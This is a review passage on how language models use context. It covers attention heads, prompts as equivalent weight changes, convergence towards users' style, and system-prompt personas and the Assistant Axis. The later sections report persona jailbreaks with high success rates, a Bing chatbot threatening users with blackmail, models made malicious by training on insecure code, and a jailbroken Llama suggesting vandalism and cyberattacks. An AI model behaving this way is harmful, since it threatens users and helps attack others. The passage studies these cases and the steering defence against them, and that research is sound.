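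Which heads matter therefore depends on what the prompt does. When a prompt sets a task with a few examples, the output depends mainly on function-vector heads. A long conversation repeats names and phrases, so it is closer to the later-token measure and probably depends more on induction heads, but neither study tested chat. Both studies also compared the heads only in models that are small by current standards. Opiełka and colleagues found function-vector heads in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters but did not compare them with induction heads.

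Yin and Steinhardt studied saved training checkpoints from a set of models and saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

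### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

Dherin and colleagues take a different approach. Instead of identifying heads, they work out the temporary weight change that is equivalent to a context, which falls on a block's feed-forward layer. Let a be the attention layer's output at some token when the context is absent, and a_C its output at the same token when the context is present. The difference δ = a_C − a is everything that the context contributed. If W is the first weight matrix of the feed-forward layer, the equivalent change is:

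ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels the ‖a‖² in the denominator. Hence (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = Wa_C. The altered weights without the context give the same result as the original weights with the context, so everything computed afterwards is identical.

A case with two numbers per vector shows the arithmetic. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and let the attention output be (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it. Then δ = (0, 1) and ‖a‖² = 1. Multiplying the column (0, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives:

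| ΔW | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The new matrix W + ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). Because ΔW is one column times one row, it has rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. It doesn't change the output for any vector perpendicular to a, so (0, 1) stays (0, 1). Of all the changes that would have the required effect on a, ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries.

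Real blocks require a second adjustment, because they also add the attention output to the running total without passing it through the feed-forward layer. Dherin and colleagues account for this by adding δ to the layer's output bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds at the end. They note that this is the same kind of operation as adding a function vector. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token position and any block.

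Many current models have no such biases. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) therefore worked out equivalent changes for designs such as Gemma, Llama and Falcon. In one test, they gave Gemma 3 1B a prompt that set both a task and a persona, requesting a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For each token of the reply, they computed new weights that incorporated the prompt and the reply so far, then ran the model without context.

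With 32-bit numbers, the altered model chose the same token as the original at every step. With the less precise 16-bit numbers that models commonly use, it matched the original 87.5% of the time, and a more numerically stable version of the method raised this to 100%. The prompt's entire effect on the model's predictions, including the robot's annoyance, could be written as changes to the weights.

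### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The computer never calculates or stores ΔW when it runs the model normally, so the theorem doesn't show that a prompt retrains the model for the length of a conversation.

The ΔW for a prompt also varies from token to token. Suppose that at another token, the attention output is (0, 2) without the context and (1, 2) with it. Now δ = (1, 0) and ‖a‖² = 4, so ΔW has rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0), which is very different from the matrix in the table. This is why Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the weights for every token. Training, by contrast, makes one change that applies to all later text.

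The most important limitation is that the identity holds for any weights, even the random ones of an untrained network, which produces gibberish whatever its prompt. The identity also holds for networks that use something other than attention to take in context. The algebra guarantees that δ can be rewritten as a change in weights, but the useful part of a prompt's effect is in δ itself. Explaining why δ makes a model write like a pirate requires studying what the attention heads learned in training.

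Dherin and colleagues go further and describe reading a context as a form of learning. ΔW changes slightly with each token added to the context, and they show that these changes have the form of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. They acknowledge that this form is easy to obtain, since any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on whether the steps resemble those of real training on the same examples.

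Researchers tested this on a transformer trained for linear regression, in which each prompt lists pairs of inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear rule. They added more and more pairs to the prompt and calculated the implicit weight change at each stage. Separately, they fine-tuned the feed-forward weights on the same pairs. The error on a new input fell similarly under both procedures, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in very similar directions.

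This is evidence that a context can work like training in that setting. But the model handled numbers instead of language, and every prompt contained examples with correct answers. A system prompt such as "answer like a pirate" contains no examples, so it is unclear what fine-tuning would match it.

In another linear regression experiment, Dherin and colleagues looked for a single weight change that could replace a context for any input. They fitted it to the exact weight changes for up to 100 inputs. Fitting it to more inputs made it work better on new ones, but it remained an approximation.

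### How the descriptions fit together

Researchers can describe the same reply in terms of attention heads, vectors, weight changes or Bayes' rule. The vision scientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this scheme to language models. Bigelow and colleagues also draw on Marr for their Bayesian account.

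The Bayesian account describes the level of the problem, which is to infer the source of a text and predict accordingly. Function vectors are representations that a model could use to do this, and circuits of heads are the parts that build and use them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* notes that in a neural network the boundary between the steps of a computation and the parts that carry them out is blurry. An induction head could reasonably be classed as either. The weight-change theorem restates the whole computation in other terms, so it doesn't belong to any one level, and it would still be true if the Bayesian account were false.

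At its last step, a model scores each token by the dot product of its final vector h with a vector u for that token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(h·u). The log odds of "Yes" against "No" are therefore h·(u_yes − u_no). Adding m copies of a vector v to h changes the log odds by m × v·(u_yes − u_no), so each copy adds the same amount. If that amount is 0.5, four copies raise the log odds by 2 and multiply the odds by about 7.4.

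The term a·m in Bigelow and colleagues' equation has this form. The arithmetic is exact only for vectors added at the last layer. For vectors added at earlier layers, the equation relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions in their activation space.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, checked whether the activations themselves follow Bayes' rule. They trained small transformers on sequences of dice rolls. Each sequence came from one of three loaded dice, and the model had to infer which. In the middle layers, the activations were close to a weighted average of three vectors, one for each die, plus a part for the latest roll. As rolls accumulated, the weights in this average closely followed the correct Bayesian probabilities of the three dice. When Yan and colleagues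 overwrote these weights with values of their own, the model's predictions moved towards what those values implied. In this toy model, the activations therefore contain the factor p(c | x) from the Bayesian sum.

Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern for personas in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took a vector for each of three personas and gave the model prompts with up to 128 statements by one persona. The weight on that persona's vector rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This is weaker evidence than the evidence from dice, because nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for a persona and because they did not alter these weights to see whether the output changed too.

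The same study found a limit to the Bayesian account. Models trained on many tasks could also handle new ones, such as a die they had never encountered. For these they used activations almost at right angles to the vectors for familiar tasks. Removing those activations eliminated 85% to nearly 100% of what the models gained from context on new tasks, but at most 4% on familiar ones. When a prompt contains an unfamiliar pattern, a model may therefore use statistics of the prompt itself, rather than only choosing among sources it learned in training.

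## How models take on the style of the text before them

People in conversation pick up one another's words, sentence patterns and level of formality, mostly without noticing. Linguists call this linguistic convergence, and researchers use the same term when a language model's wording and grammar become more like the other party's. Attention makes this possible by letting the model draw on any earlier word or structure in the context as it writes a reply. Researchers have to measure convergence carefully, because a reply can resemble a message for reasons unrelated to style.

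### A score for convergence

Many studies count function words, such as "the", "and" and "of", because they have little meaning of their own and so reflect a person's style more than the topic. *Echoes of power* (2011), a study of how people echo one another, tracks 451 of these words in eight classes.

For any one feature, a common measure is:

convergence = P(reply has feature | previous message has it) − P(reply has feature)

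Suppose 30% of a model's replies contain a negation, such as "not" or "never", but 50% do when the user's message contains one. The score is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. A score of zero means that the user's negations make no difference to how often the model uses them. Without the subtraction, a model that used a negation in every reply would appear to mirror every user who used one.

The score can't exceed one minus the overall rate. If 97% of a model's replies contain a preposition, as long replies nearly always do, the score for prepositions can't exceed 0.03, however closely the model follows its users. The score also doesn't show why a reply matches the user's wording. If a user writes that a printer does not work, anyone discussing the fault will probably use "not" too.

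### ChatGPT and its users

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied this measure to WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

For comparison, Blevins scored two collections of English conversations between people: DailyDialog, which has short everyday dialogues from websites for English learners, and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The noun column is an average over the 100 most frequent nouns in each collection.

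| Who converges (English) | Function words | Negations only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, towards its users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users, towards ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.036 | about 0 | 0.132 |
| People asking for Ubuntu help | 0.022 | about 0 | 0.104 |
| People giving Ubuntu help | 0.020 | about 0 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT converged towards its users about twice as strongly as they did towards it on function words, and three times as strongly on nouns. The users matched ChatGPT's language much as people match each other's, except that they matched negations more. ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages, with function-word scores 95% to 213% higher than theirs.

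The helpers in the Ubuntu chats converged no more than the people they were helping, which is evidence that the gap doesn't come from a tendency to reuse the terms of a question when answering it. Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. The English WildChat sample has about ten times as many tokens as the Ubuntu sample for the same number of conversations, and a long reply is more likely to contain any given noun. The noun score also reflects topic as much as style, since a model explaining a function in a piece of code can hardly avoid the word "function".

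Blevins also tested whether convergence grows as a conversation goes on, measuring 32 trends, one for each combination of language, speaker and feature type. Ten were statistically significant, some rising and others falling. On function words, for example, both speakers' convergence scores rose over the conversation in Russian and fell in Portuguese. So the matching happens from one message to the next, at a rate that doesn't consistently rise or fall. Blevins points out that two speakers who keep matching at a steady rate can still end up sounding more alike.

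### Putting a model in a human's place

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took written dialogues between two people and had a model replace one of the speakers from the sixth turn onwards. The dialogues came from everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews. Unlike a chat log, they show how a person answered the same message. The sixteen models were eight sizes of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

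The models' replies often matched the preceding message better than the line the human had originally spoken at that point did, and nearly always better than a random line from the same collection.

The clearest result is that models reused more words from the previous message than humans did, significantly so in 79% of the 48 combinations of model and collection. In the everyday dialogues, 76% of the words in human replies were new, compared with 68% for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and 73% for the instruction-tuned version. For function words, models exceeded the human level in 10% to 56% of the combinations, depending on the class of word.

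Some of that function-word convergence isn't mirroring, because the measure also counts a match when two messages both lack a type of word. The largest base Llama model rarely used quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", and its rate was about the same whether or not the preceding message contained one. Because quantifiers are uncommon in the dialogues, it often matched its partner by leaving them out. Instruction-tuned models, by contrast, used conjunctions so often that they matched their partners less well.

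The models' first replies also tended to resemble the earlier lines of the speaker the model had replaced more than those of the other speaker, and the human replies showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that models infer a hidden source, because a good prediction of the next line in a dialogue depends on who is about to speak as well as what the other person just said.

Blevins and colleagues suggest that models converge because they are pretrained on complete documents, often by a single author, in which the style stays the same throughout. This is the same argument as the one about "favourite" and "colour", and it is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They found that instruction-tuned models converged less than base models on most measures. The main exception was proper nouns. In the everyday dialogues, the instruction-tuned models repeated names from the previous message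 2.5 to 4.6 times as often as the humans did, and 1.8 to 3.8 times as often as their own base versions.

### Copying, topic and length

Another analysis of the same generated dialogues seems to contradict this. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) used a parser to break the sentences in the everyday collection into grammar rules, such as "a noun phrase can consist of a determiner and a noun". For every rule in the human's message, Eberstadt checked whether the next reply used it too. The checks were made at the same 1,901 points in the dialogues for each of the sixteen models.

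By this count, instruction tuning increased the overlap in all eight pairs of models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of rules that reappeared rose from 16% to 22%. Across all pairs, the odds of a rule reappearing were 1.56 times as high for the instruction-tuned models as for the base models. Every instruction-tuned model also showed more overlap than the humans did, whereas the base models were close to the human level.

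Instruction-tuned replies overlap more because they use more grammatical rules. A reply with three full clauses will use many of the most common rules of English whatever it is answering, while "Thank you" can share hardly any rules with the message before it. Eberstadt tested for this by comparing each reply with a message from an unrelated conversation, and the instruction-tuned models overlapped more with those messages too. Replacing the unrelated message with the real one multiplied the odds of overlap by about 3.2 for base models but only 2.4 for instruction-tuned ones. The second row below gives the ratio of these two figures.

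| What the comparison measures | Odds ratio, instruction-tuned against base |
|---|---|
| Overlap with the message that the reply answers | 1.56 |
| Extra overlap with that message, compared with an unrelated one | 0.73 |
| Overlap when the replies contain equal amounts of syntax | 0.60 |

When replies contain the same number of different grammar rules, instruction tuning lowers the odds of reuse by 40%. Holding that number equal also changes the comparison with humans. Every base model reused more of its partner's grammar than the human did, with odds about 2.0 to 2.5 times as high. Five of the instruction-tuned models exceeded the human by a smaller margin, and the other three didn't differ detectably from the human.

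This resolves most of the conflict. Post-training makes replies richer in grammatical structure, which raises their total overlap with the user's message, but it also weakens the model's tendency to reuse what the user has just written. A user who compares the two messages will still notice more shared grammar, even though less of it comes from the model copying that user.

Shared topic may also explain some of the extra overlap, and these comparisons can't rule it out. The reply shares a subject with the real message but not with the unrelated one, and some constructions go with particular subjects. For instance, a question about prices and its answer both tend to contain amounts and units. Instruction-tuned replies were also closer in meaning to the preceding message than base replies in all eight pairs, while their overlap in vocabulary rose in four pairs and fell in four. Post-training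 may therefore keep a model more on topic while making it copy less grammar.

The 0.60 figure is also descriptive, not causal, as Eberstadt acknowledges, because the model determines how much syntax its reply contains. Only the generated replies were limited to 40 tokens, which adds further doubt to the comparison with people.

### Grammar without a shared topic

Researchers have to choose the sentences themselves to separate grammar from topic. Psychologists did this in the 1980s when they studied an effect in people called structural priming. English allows both "The woman gave the man the book" and "The woman gave the book to the man". People who have just heard or read one of these patterns are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even when that sentence is about something else.

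Sinclair and colleagues (2022) and Jumelet and colleagues (2024) found that language models similarly give a sentence a higher probability if the sentence before it had the same structure, particularly if the two share words. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested whether this effect also appears in text that models write.

In one experiment, seven base models received a complete sentence followed by the beginning of another, such as "The student sent the". The model could continue with "teacher a letter" or "letter to the teacher", or with something that used neither pattern. Even when the two sentences were unrelated in content, completions with a given pattern were more common after a sentence with the same pattern than after a sentence with the alternative pattern, a sentence with neither, or no sentence at all.

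Repeated words might explain part of the effect for "letter to the teacher", because the model has just read another "to" and reading a token makes a model more likely to produce it. The pattern in "teacher a letter" has no word like "to" that marks it, so the increase there is better evidence that models reuse the structure itself. Pucci and colleagues tested only this one pair of constructions, in English, and sorted most of the completions with a classifier that agreed with human labels about 86% to 90% of the time.

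Models were generally more likely to keep the previous sentence's structure when the new sentence reused one of its nouns, as when "The man sent the" followed a sentence about a man. Completions that kept the structure also repeated more words and stayed closer in meaning. Copying grammar and staying on topic are therefore separate causes, but they reinforce each other and nearly always occur together in ordinary conversation.

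In people, rare structures prime more strongly than common ones. Jumelet and colleagues found the same in models, and Eberstadt's results are similar. In all sixteen models, the extra overlap from the real message was larger for rarer rules. A Bayesian reader would behave this way, since an unusual construction gives more information about how someone writes than a common one. But rare constructions are also more likely to belong to a particular topic, so the dialogue data can't show whether the larger overlap comes from stronger priming or from shared topic.

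### What each stage of post-training changes

Post-training usually has several stages, and comparing a base model with a finished one doesn't show which stage caused a difference between them. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied ten series of open models whose developers had published a version after every stage. They wrote 287 requests and produced each one in standard American English and in other forms, including British spelling, informal English, African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) and Nigerian Pidgin.

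This design holds the topic constant because the same request appears in every form. The researchers also ignored any text a reply copied from the request. Their convergence ratio divides the difference between the two replies by the difference between the two requests. If British-style words are 50 percentage points more common in one version of a request than in the other, and 5 points more common in the reply to it, the ratio is 0.1. The results aren't comparable with the scores from WildChat.

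OLMo 2 7B's ratio for British spelling was 0.171 in the base model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies, lowered it to 0.120. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one, lowered it to 0.058, and a final stage of reinforcement learning left it at 0.060. Zephyr 7B's ratio for informal English fell from 0.422 in the base model to 0.013 after preference training. The preference stage reduced the matching of informal English in all ten model series and of British spelling in nine. Formality was an exception, as replies to formal requests remained more formal.

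Grammar from African American English was already rare in the replies before post-training, and almost absent afterwards. The models could still produce it. When Kou and colleagues asked the preference-trained OLMo 2 7B to reply in that variety, it used the features they tracked at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default. Post-training had changed the model's default but left much of the ability in place, as one would expect if post-training mainly changes the prior.

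Preference training can also have uneven effects even when a model's replies look uniform. Kou and colleagues measured how much each round of training raised the probability of a reply that matched the user's variety of English. After adjusting for how likely the replies were beforehand, they found that training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series. They designed this test after registering their plans for the study. It also compares spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so it can't show that social prestige is the reason for the difference.

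Developers could train a model to converge more on the user's dialect. Kou and colleagues repeated the preference-training stage of OLMo 2 1B with added pairs of replies in which the better reply used the user's dialect. Adding up to 20,000 pairs, 14% of the data, did not change convergence on dialect features that were absent from the pairs. With 60,000, a third of the data, convergence rose in all four training runs, but the model also began to use dialect in replies to people who had written in standard English. A more balanced set of examples largely prevented this, but the model still sometimes used dialect when the user had asked for standard English.

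### Chatbots in late 2026

On October 2, 2026, Kou and colleagues gave five commercial chatbots every version of 100 of their requests. The table gives the convergence ratios.

| Chatbot | British spelling | Informal English | African American English | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.187 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 | 0.022 | −0.003 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.089 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.189 |
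| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.190 | 0.037 | 0.009 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.191 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.502 |

Each chatbot answered each version only once, so the small differences between them may be chance, but the large ones are more informative. Kimi's replies to Nigerian Pidgin and standard English requests differed about half as much as the requests themselves did, while none of the five chatbots used more than a trace of African American English. The same chatbot can match one feature of a user's language and ignore another.

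These low ratios suggest that topic explains a good part of the convergence in the older ChatGPT logs, where nothing held the topic constant. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two studies measured different features in different models. A more direct test would be to count function words in replies to paired requests on the same topic, which neither study did.

Models also match style only weakly when they continue a person's text. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities that they associated with lower or higher social class. The labels are rough because the researchers inferred class from subject matter, such as poverty and frugality for lower class and golf and sailing for higher class. GPT-5 and three open models completed each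 text from its first 25 words, and the researchers compared the completions with the originals on 94 features of grammar, vocabulary and length.

The models' completions reflected the difference between the groups on a few features, such as the share of pronouns and adverbs, and missed or distorted it on most others. On Reddit, people in the higher-class communities used slightly longer words, but the completions had similar word lengths for both groups. Explicitly asking the models to keep the same style, tone and diction didn't change this.

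When the prompt also named the writer's class, all four models exaggerated the class difference in word length, using shorter words than the lower-class writers did and longer words than the higher-class writers did. The class label affected word length more than 25 words of the person's own writing did.

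## How a prompt gives the model a role

A short label in the prompt, like the ones for social class, can also give a chatbot a role. For example, when developers put "You are a ship's doctor" in the system prompt, the model answers a question about seasickness in the first person, perhaps with a story about a rough crossing.

### One sentence as evidence about the speaker

On the Bayesian account, the sentence "You are a ship's doctor" in a system prompt is evidence about who will speak. Suppose that without a system prompt, the odds of a reply coming from a ship's doctor are 1 to 100,000, and that the sentence is a million times as likely to appear before a ship's doctor's reply as before anybody else's. The sentence then raises the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. With these invented figures, it raises the odds about as much as twenty sample answers that each double them.

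A base model has less reason to treat "You are a ship's doctor" as strong evidence about the voice of the text that follows. On the web, the sentence might open a text adventure or a quiz, and the next paragraph might be narration. Post-training uses many conversations in which the assistant's replies fit the system prompt, so the model learns that the description applies to the voice of the reply. The coin-flip experiments are consistent with this, since instruction-tuned models made somewhat better use of a written statement than base models did.

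The system prompt doesn't fully determine the model's role. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training leaves the model with a probability distribution over versions of the Assistant, and that the context of each conversation narrows it further. Later messages are also evidence about which role the model should play. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research finding that assigned personas tend to fade over long conversations.

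The sentence also fits both a ship's doctor and an AI assistant doing a ship's doctor's job. Their medical advice might be identical, but a personal question can reveal which one is answering. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from. It replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab.

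### The role-play account

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot built from a base model and a hidden opening text. The text describes one of the speakers, such as a helpful AI, and includes sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is what someone fitting that description would say next. The conversation adds to the description and can override it, so a user can get the chatbot to play a role its developers never intended. In February 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and claimed to be in love with them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and rogue AIs are stock characters in the training text.

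They compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, who knows the part in advance. In their example, a chatbot playing 20 questions agrees to think of an object but may not have chosen one. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. Similarly, the ship's doctor may have no particular age or home port until the text mentions one. A model that reasons in writing could write down an object first, but software that follows OpenAI's format would remove that note before the next question.

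Shanahan and colleagues draw partly on the pseudonymous writer janus, who in 2022 described a language model as a simulator and its characters as simulacra. On this view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, although a character can behave as if it had them. A user who provokes threats from a chatbot therefore hasn't uncovered its true self, because there is no true self beneath the characters it plays.

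### Whether the assistant is more than a role

Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to base models. Marks and colleagues extend it to post-trained models in what they call the persona selection model. In their account, each training conversation is evidence about the Assistant's character, so post-training makes the model more likely to play characters who would give the replies developers reward. The Assistant is still a character, with traits drawn from the people and fictional AIs in the pretraining text. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar, and why a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

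The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that developers never defined this character coherently. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), patterns from pretraining and post-training fill the gaps.

Other writers think that post-training has made this one character more than a role. *On the functional self of LLMs* argues that a base model has no reason to identify with any of the people it imitates, whereas a post-trained model acquires beliefs about itself and settles into a consistent persona. *The Artificial Self* suggests that AI systems, like people, may be poorly described as choosing an identity from a range of possible personalities. People form their identities with some idea of who they are and evidence of how they have behaved.

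*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes an online debate between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, who worked on the persona selection model. Lindsey recast the dispute as the empirical question of whether post-training gives the Assistant a different status from other characters the model can play, such as John F. Kennedy. He finds it intuitively plausible that it does, but thinks a lot of evidence challenges this view.

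One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments suggests the symmetry is at least partly broken. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. If it landed heads, the assistant would solve a dice problem, and if tails, it would write code for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the post-trained model favoured the outcome leading to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. The model was writing the user's words, so a preference that belonged only to the Assistant's part should have had no effect. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes.

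Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for such leakage inside Gemma 3 4B in *Many Are My Names*. They gave the model system prompts of the form "You are X", where X was a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. They also had it write stories. They then used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or behaviour.

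A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the default assistant and for every role, including the dog. A feature for being Google's Gemma was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the role. With one exception, features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of the stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that an assigned role keeps and adds to a core of the assistant that a character in a story lacks.

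The comparison with stories isn't entirely fair, because the assistant and the assigned roles answered largely the same emotional messages, while a request for a story involves no upset user to comfort. Some of the shared core may therefore come from replying to a person. Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B, but that is also a small model.

These results favour a mixed view, in which post-training builds the Assistant from the same material as other characters but gives it an influence that they lack. The persona selection model can accommodate this view, but its flexibility is also a weakness. In a discussion of the essay, one reader objected that the persona selection model could also have explained the opposite of some results the essay cites. Training on insecure code made models malicious, but if it hadn't, supporters could have pointed out that most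 insecure code comes from careless programmers. One co-author replied that the training examples look egregious or malicious. He also cited a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century. The reader admitted that the opposite of this result would have been harder to explain. Correct predictions made before an experiment would be stronger evidence for the persona selection model.

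Reinforcement learning may also weaken the account over time. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts it as roughly true for now but notes that a reasoning model generates several answers and compares them, a procedure that has nothing to do with character. A persona can still influence which answers the model generates and which one it chooses. Marks and colleagues likewise expect that much more post-training could produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any persona.

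### Persona vectors

Researchers can also measure a model's character in its activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to single traits, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. To find a trait's vector, they took the average activations for replies that show the trait and subtracted the average for replies that don't. Adding the vector to the model's activations brings out the trait, and measuring how far the activations point along it shows how strongly the trait is present.

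According to Marks and colleagues, system prompts, examples in the context and training data can all move a model along the same persona vectors. A prompt that tells a model to be a flatterer and training that makes it one may therefore work partly through the same internal representation.

### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues used a similar method to map whole characters in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude Sonnet 4's help, they listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Asking all 240 questions under each system prompt gave 1,200 responses per role. They collected another 1,200 from the default assistant, using either no system prompt or a neutral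 one such as "Respond as yourself".

GPT-4.1 mini then classified each response as playing the role fully, playing it somewhat while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it at all. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, separately for the responses that played it fully and those that played it somewhat. They kept the averages that came from at least ten responses as role vectors, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

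They analysed the vectors with principal component analysis. This technique finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, even though each vector contains thousands of numbers.

In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The roles' positions along it were similar across models, with a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. On a scale from 0 to 1 that spans all the roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of this direction, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine directions.

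Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

A reply's position is the dot product of its average activation with this axis scaled to length one. A high value means the model is close to its default assistant. The axis pointed in a similar direction to the main component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction). Lu and colleagues recommend defining the axis this way for other models, because a model's main component might represent something else.

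The main component depends on which roles go into the analysis. A list of only professions, for example, would leave out the ghosts at the far end. However, when Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main component ran from flippant and bitter to conscientious and calm, so the contrast doesn't depend on that one list of roles. The persona directions explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations when the models answered messages from real chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

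### The same axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on responses written by the post-trained version and found nearly identical components. This shows that the base model already distinguishes such characters when reading, but not that it would use the distinction when writing.

In a steering experiment, researchers added the axis from post-trained models to the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then had the base models complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end led to more completions with supportive and professional speakers, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with speakers who had a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to start as a direction for helpful people and become associated with AI during post-training. This fits the claim that post-training selects and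 refines a character the model could already write.

### Steering a model into and out of roles

To test whether the axis affects role-play, Lu and colleagues gave post-trained models 50 roles close to the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models usually did the job while identifying as an AI. Steering them away from the assistant end made them more likely to become the character. Qwen, given the debugger role, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose whatever their role.

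Steering in the other direction, towards the assistant, made the models harder to misuse. Lu and colleagues tested this with 1,100 jailbreaks that combine a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, while the questions alone drew harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Steering lowered the jailbreaks' success rate significantly, usually without making the models refuse. In one example, Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. It suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with it.

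### Conversations that move a model along the axis

A model can also move along the axis without being asked to play a role. Lu and colleagues tested three models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 acting as the users. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever model acted as the user.

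Grouping the users' messages by meaning showed which kinds led to replies near each end:

| Replies near the assistant end | Replies far from the assistant end |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on the model's own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what the model experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests for writing in a particular voice |
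| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

The meaning of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message. This result looks more like a model responding to each message in a conversation that keeps getting more intense than the gradual loosening suggested by the term "persona drift". The analysis can't fully separate these explanations, because each message also depends on the conversation before it.

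In one conversation, a jailbreak had made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it was answering unethical requests. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

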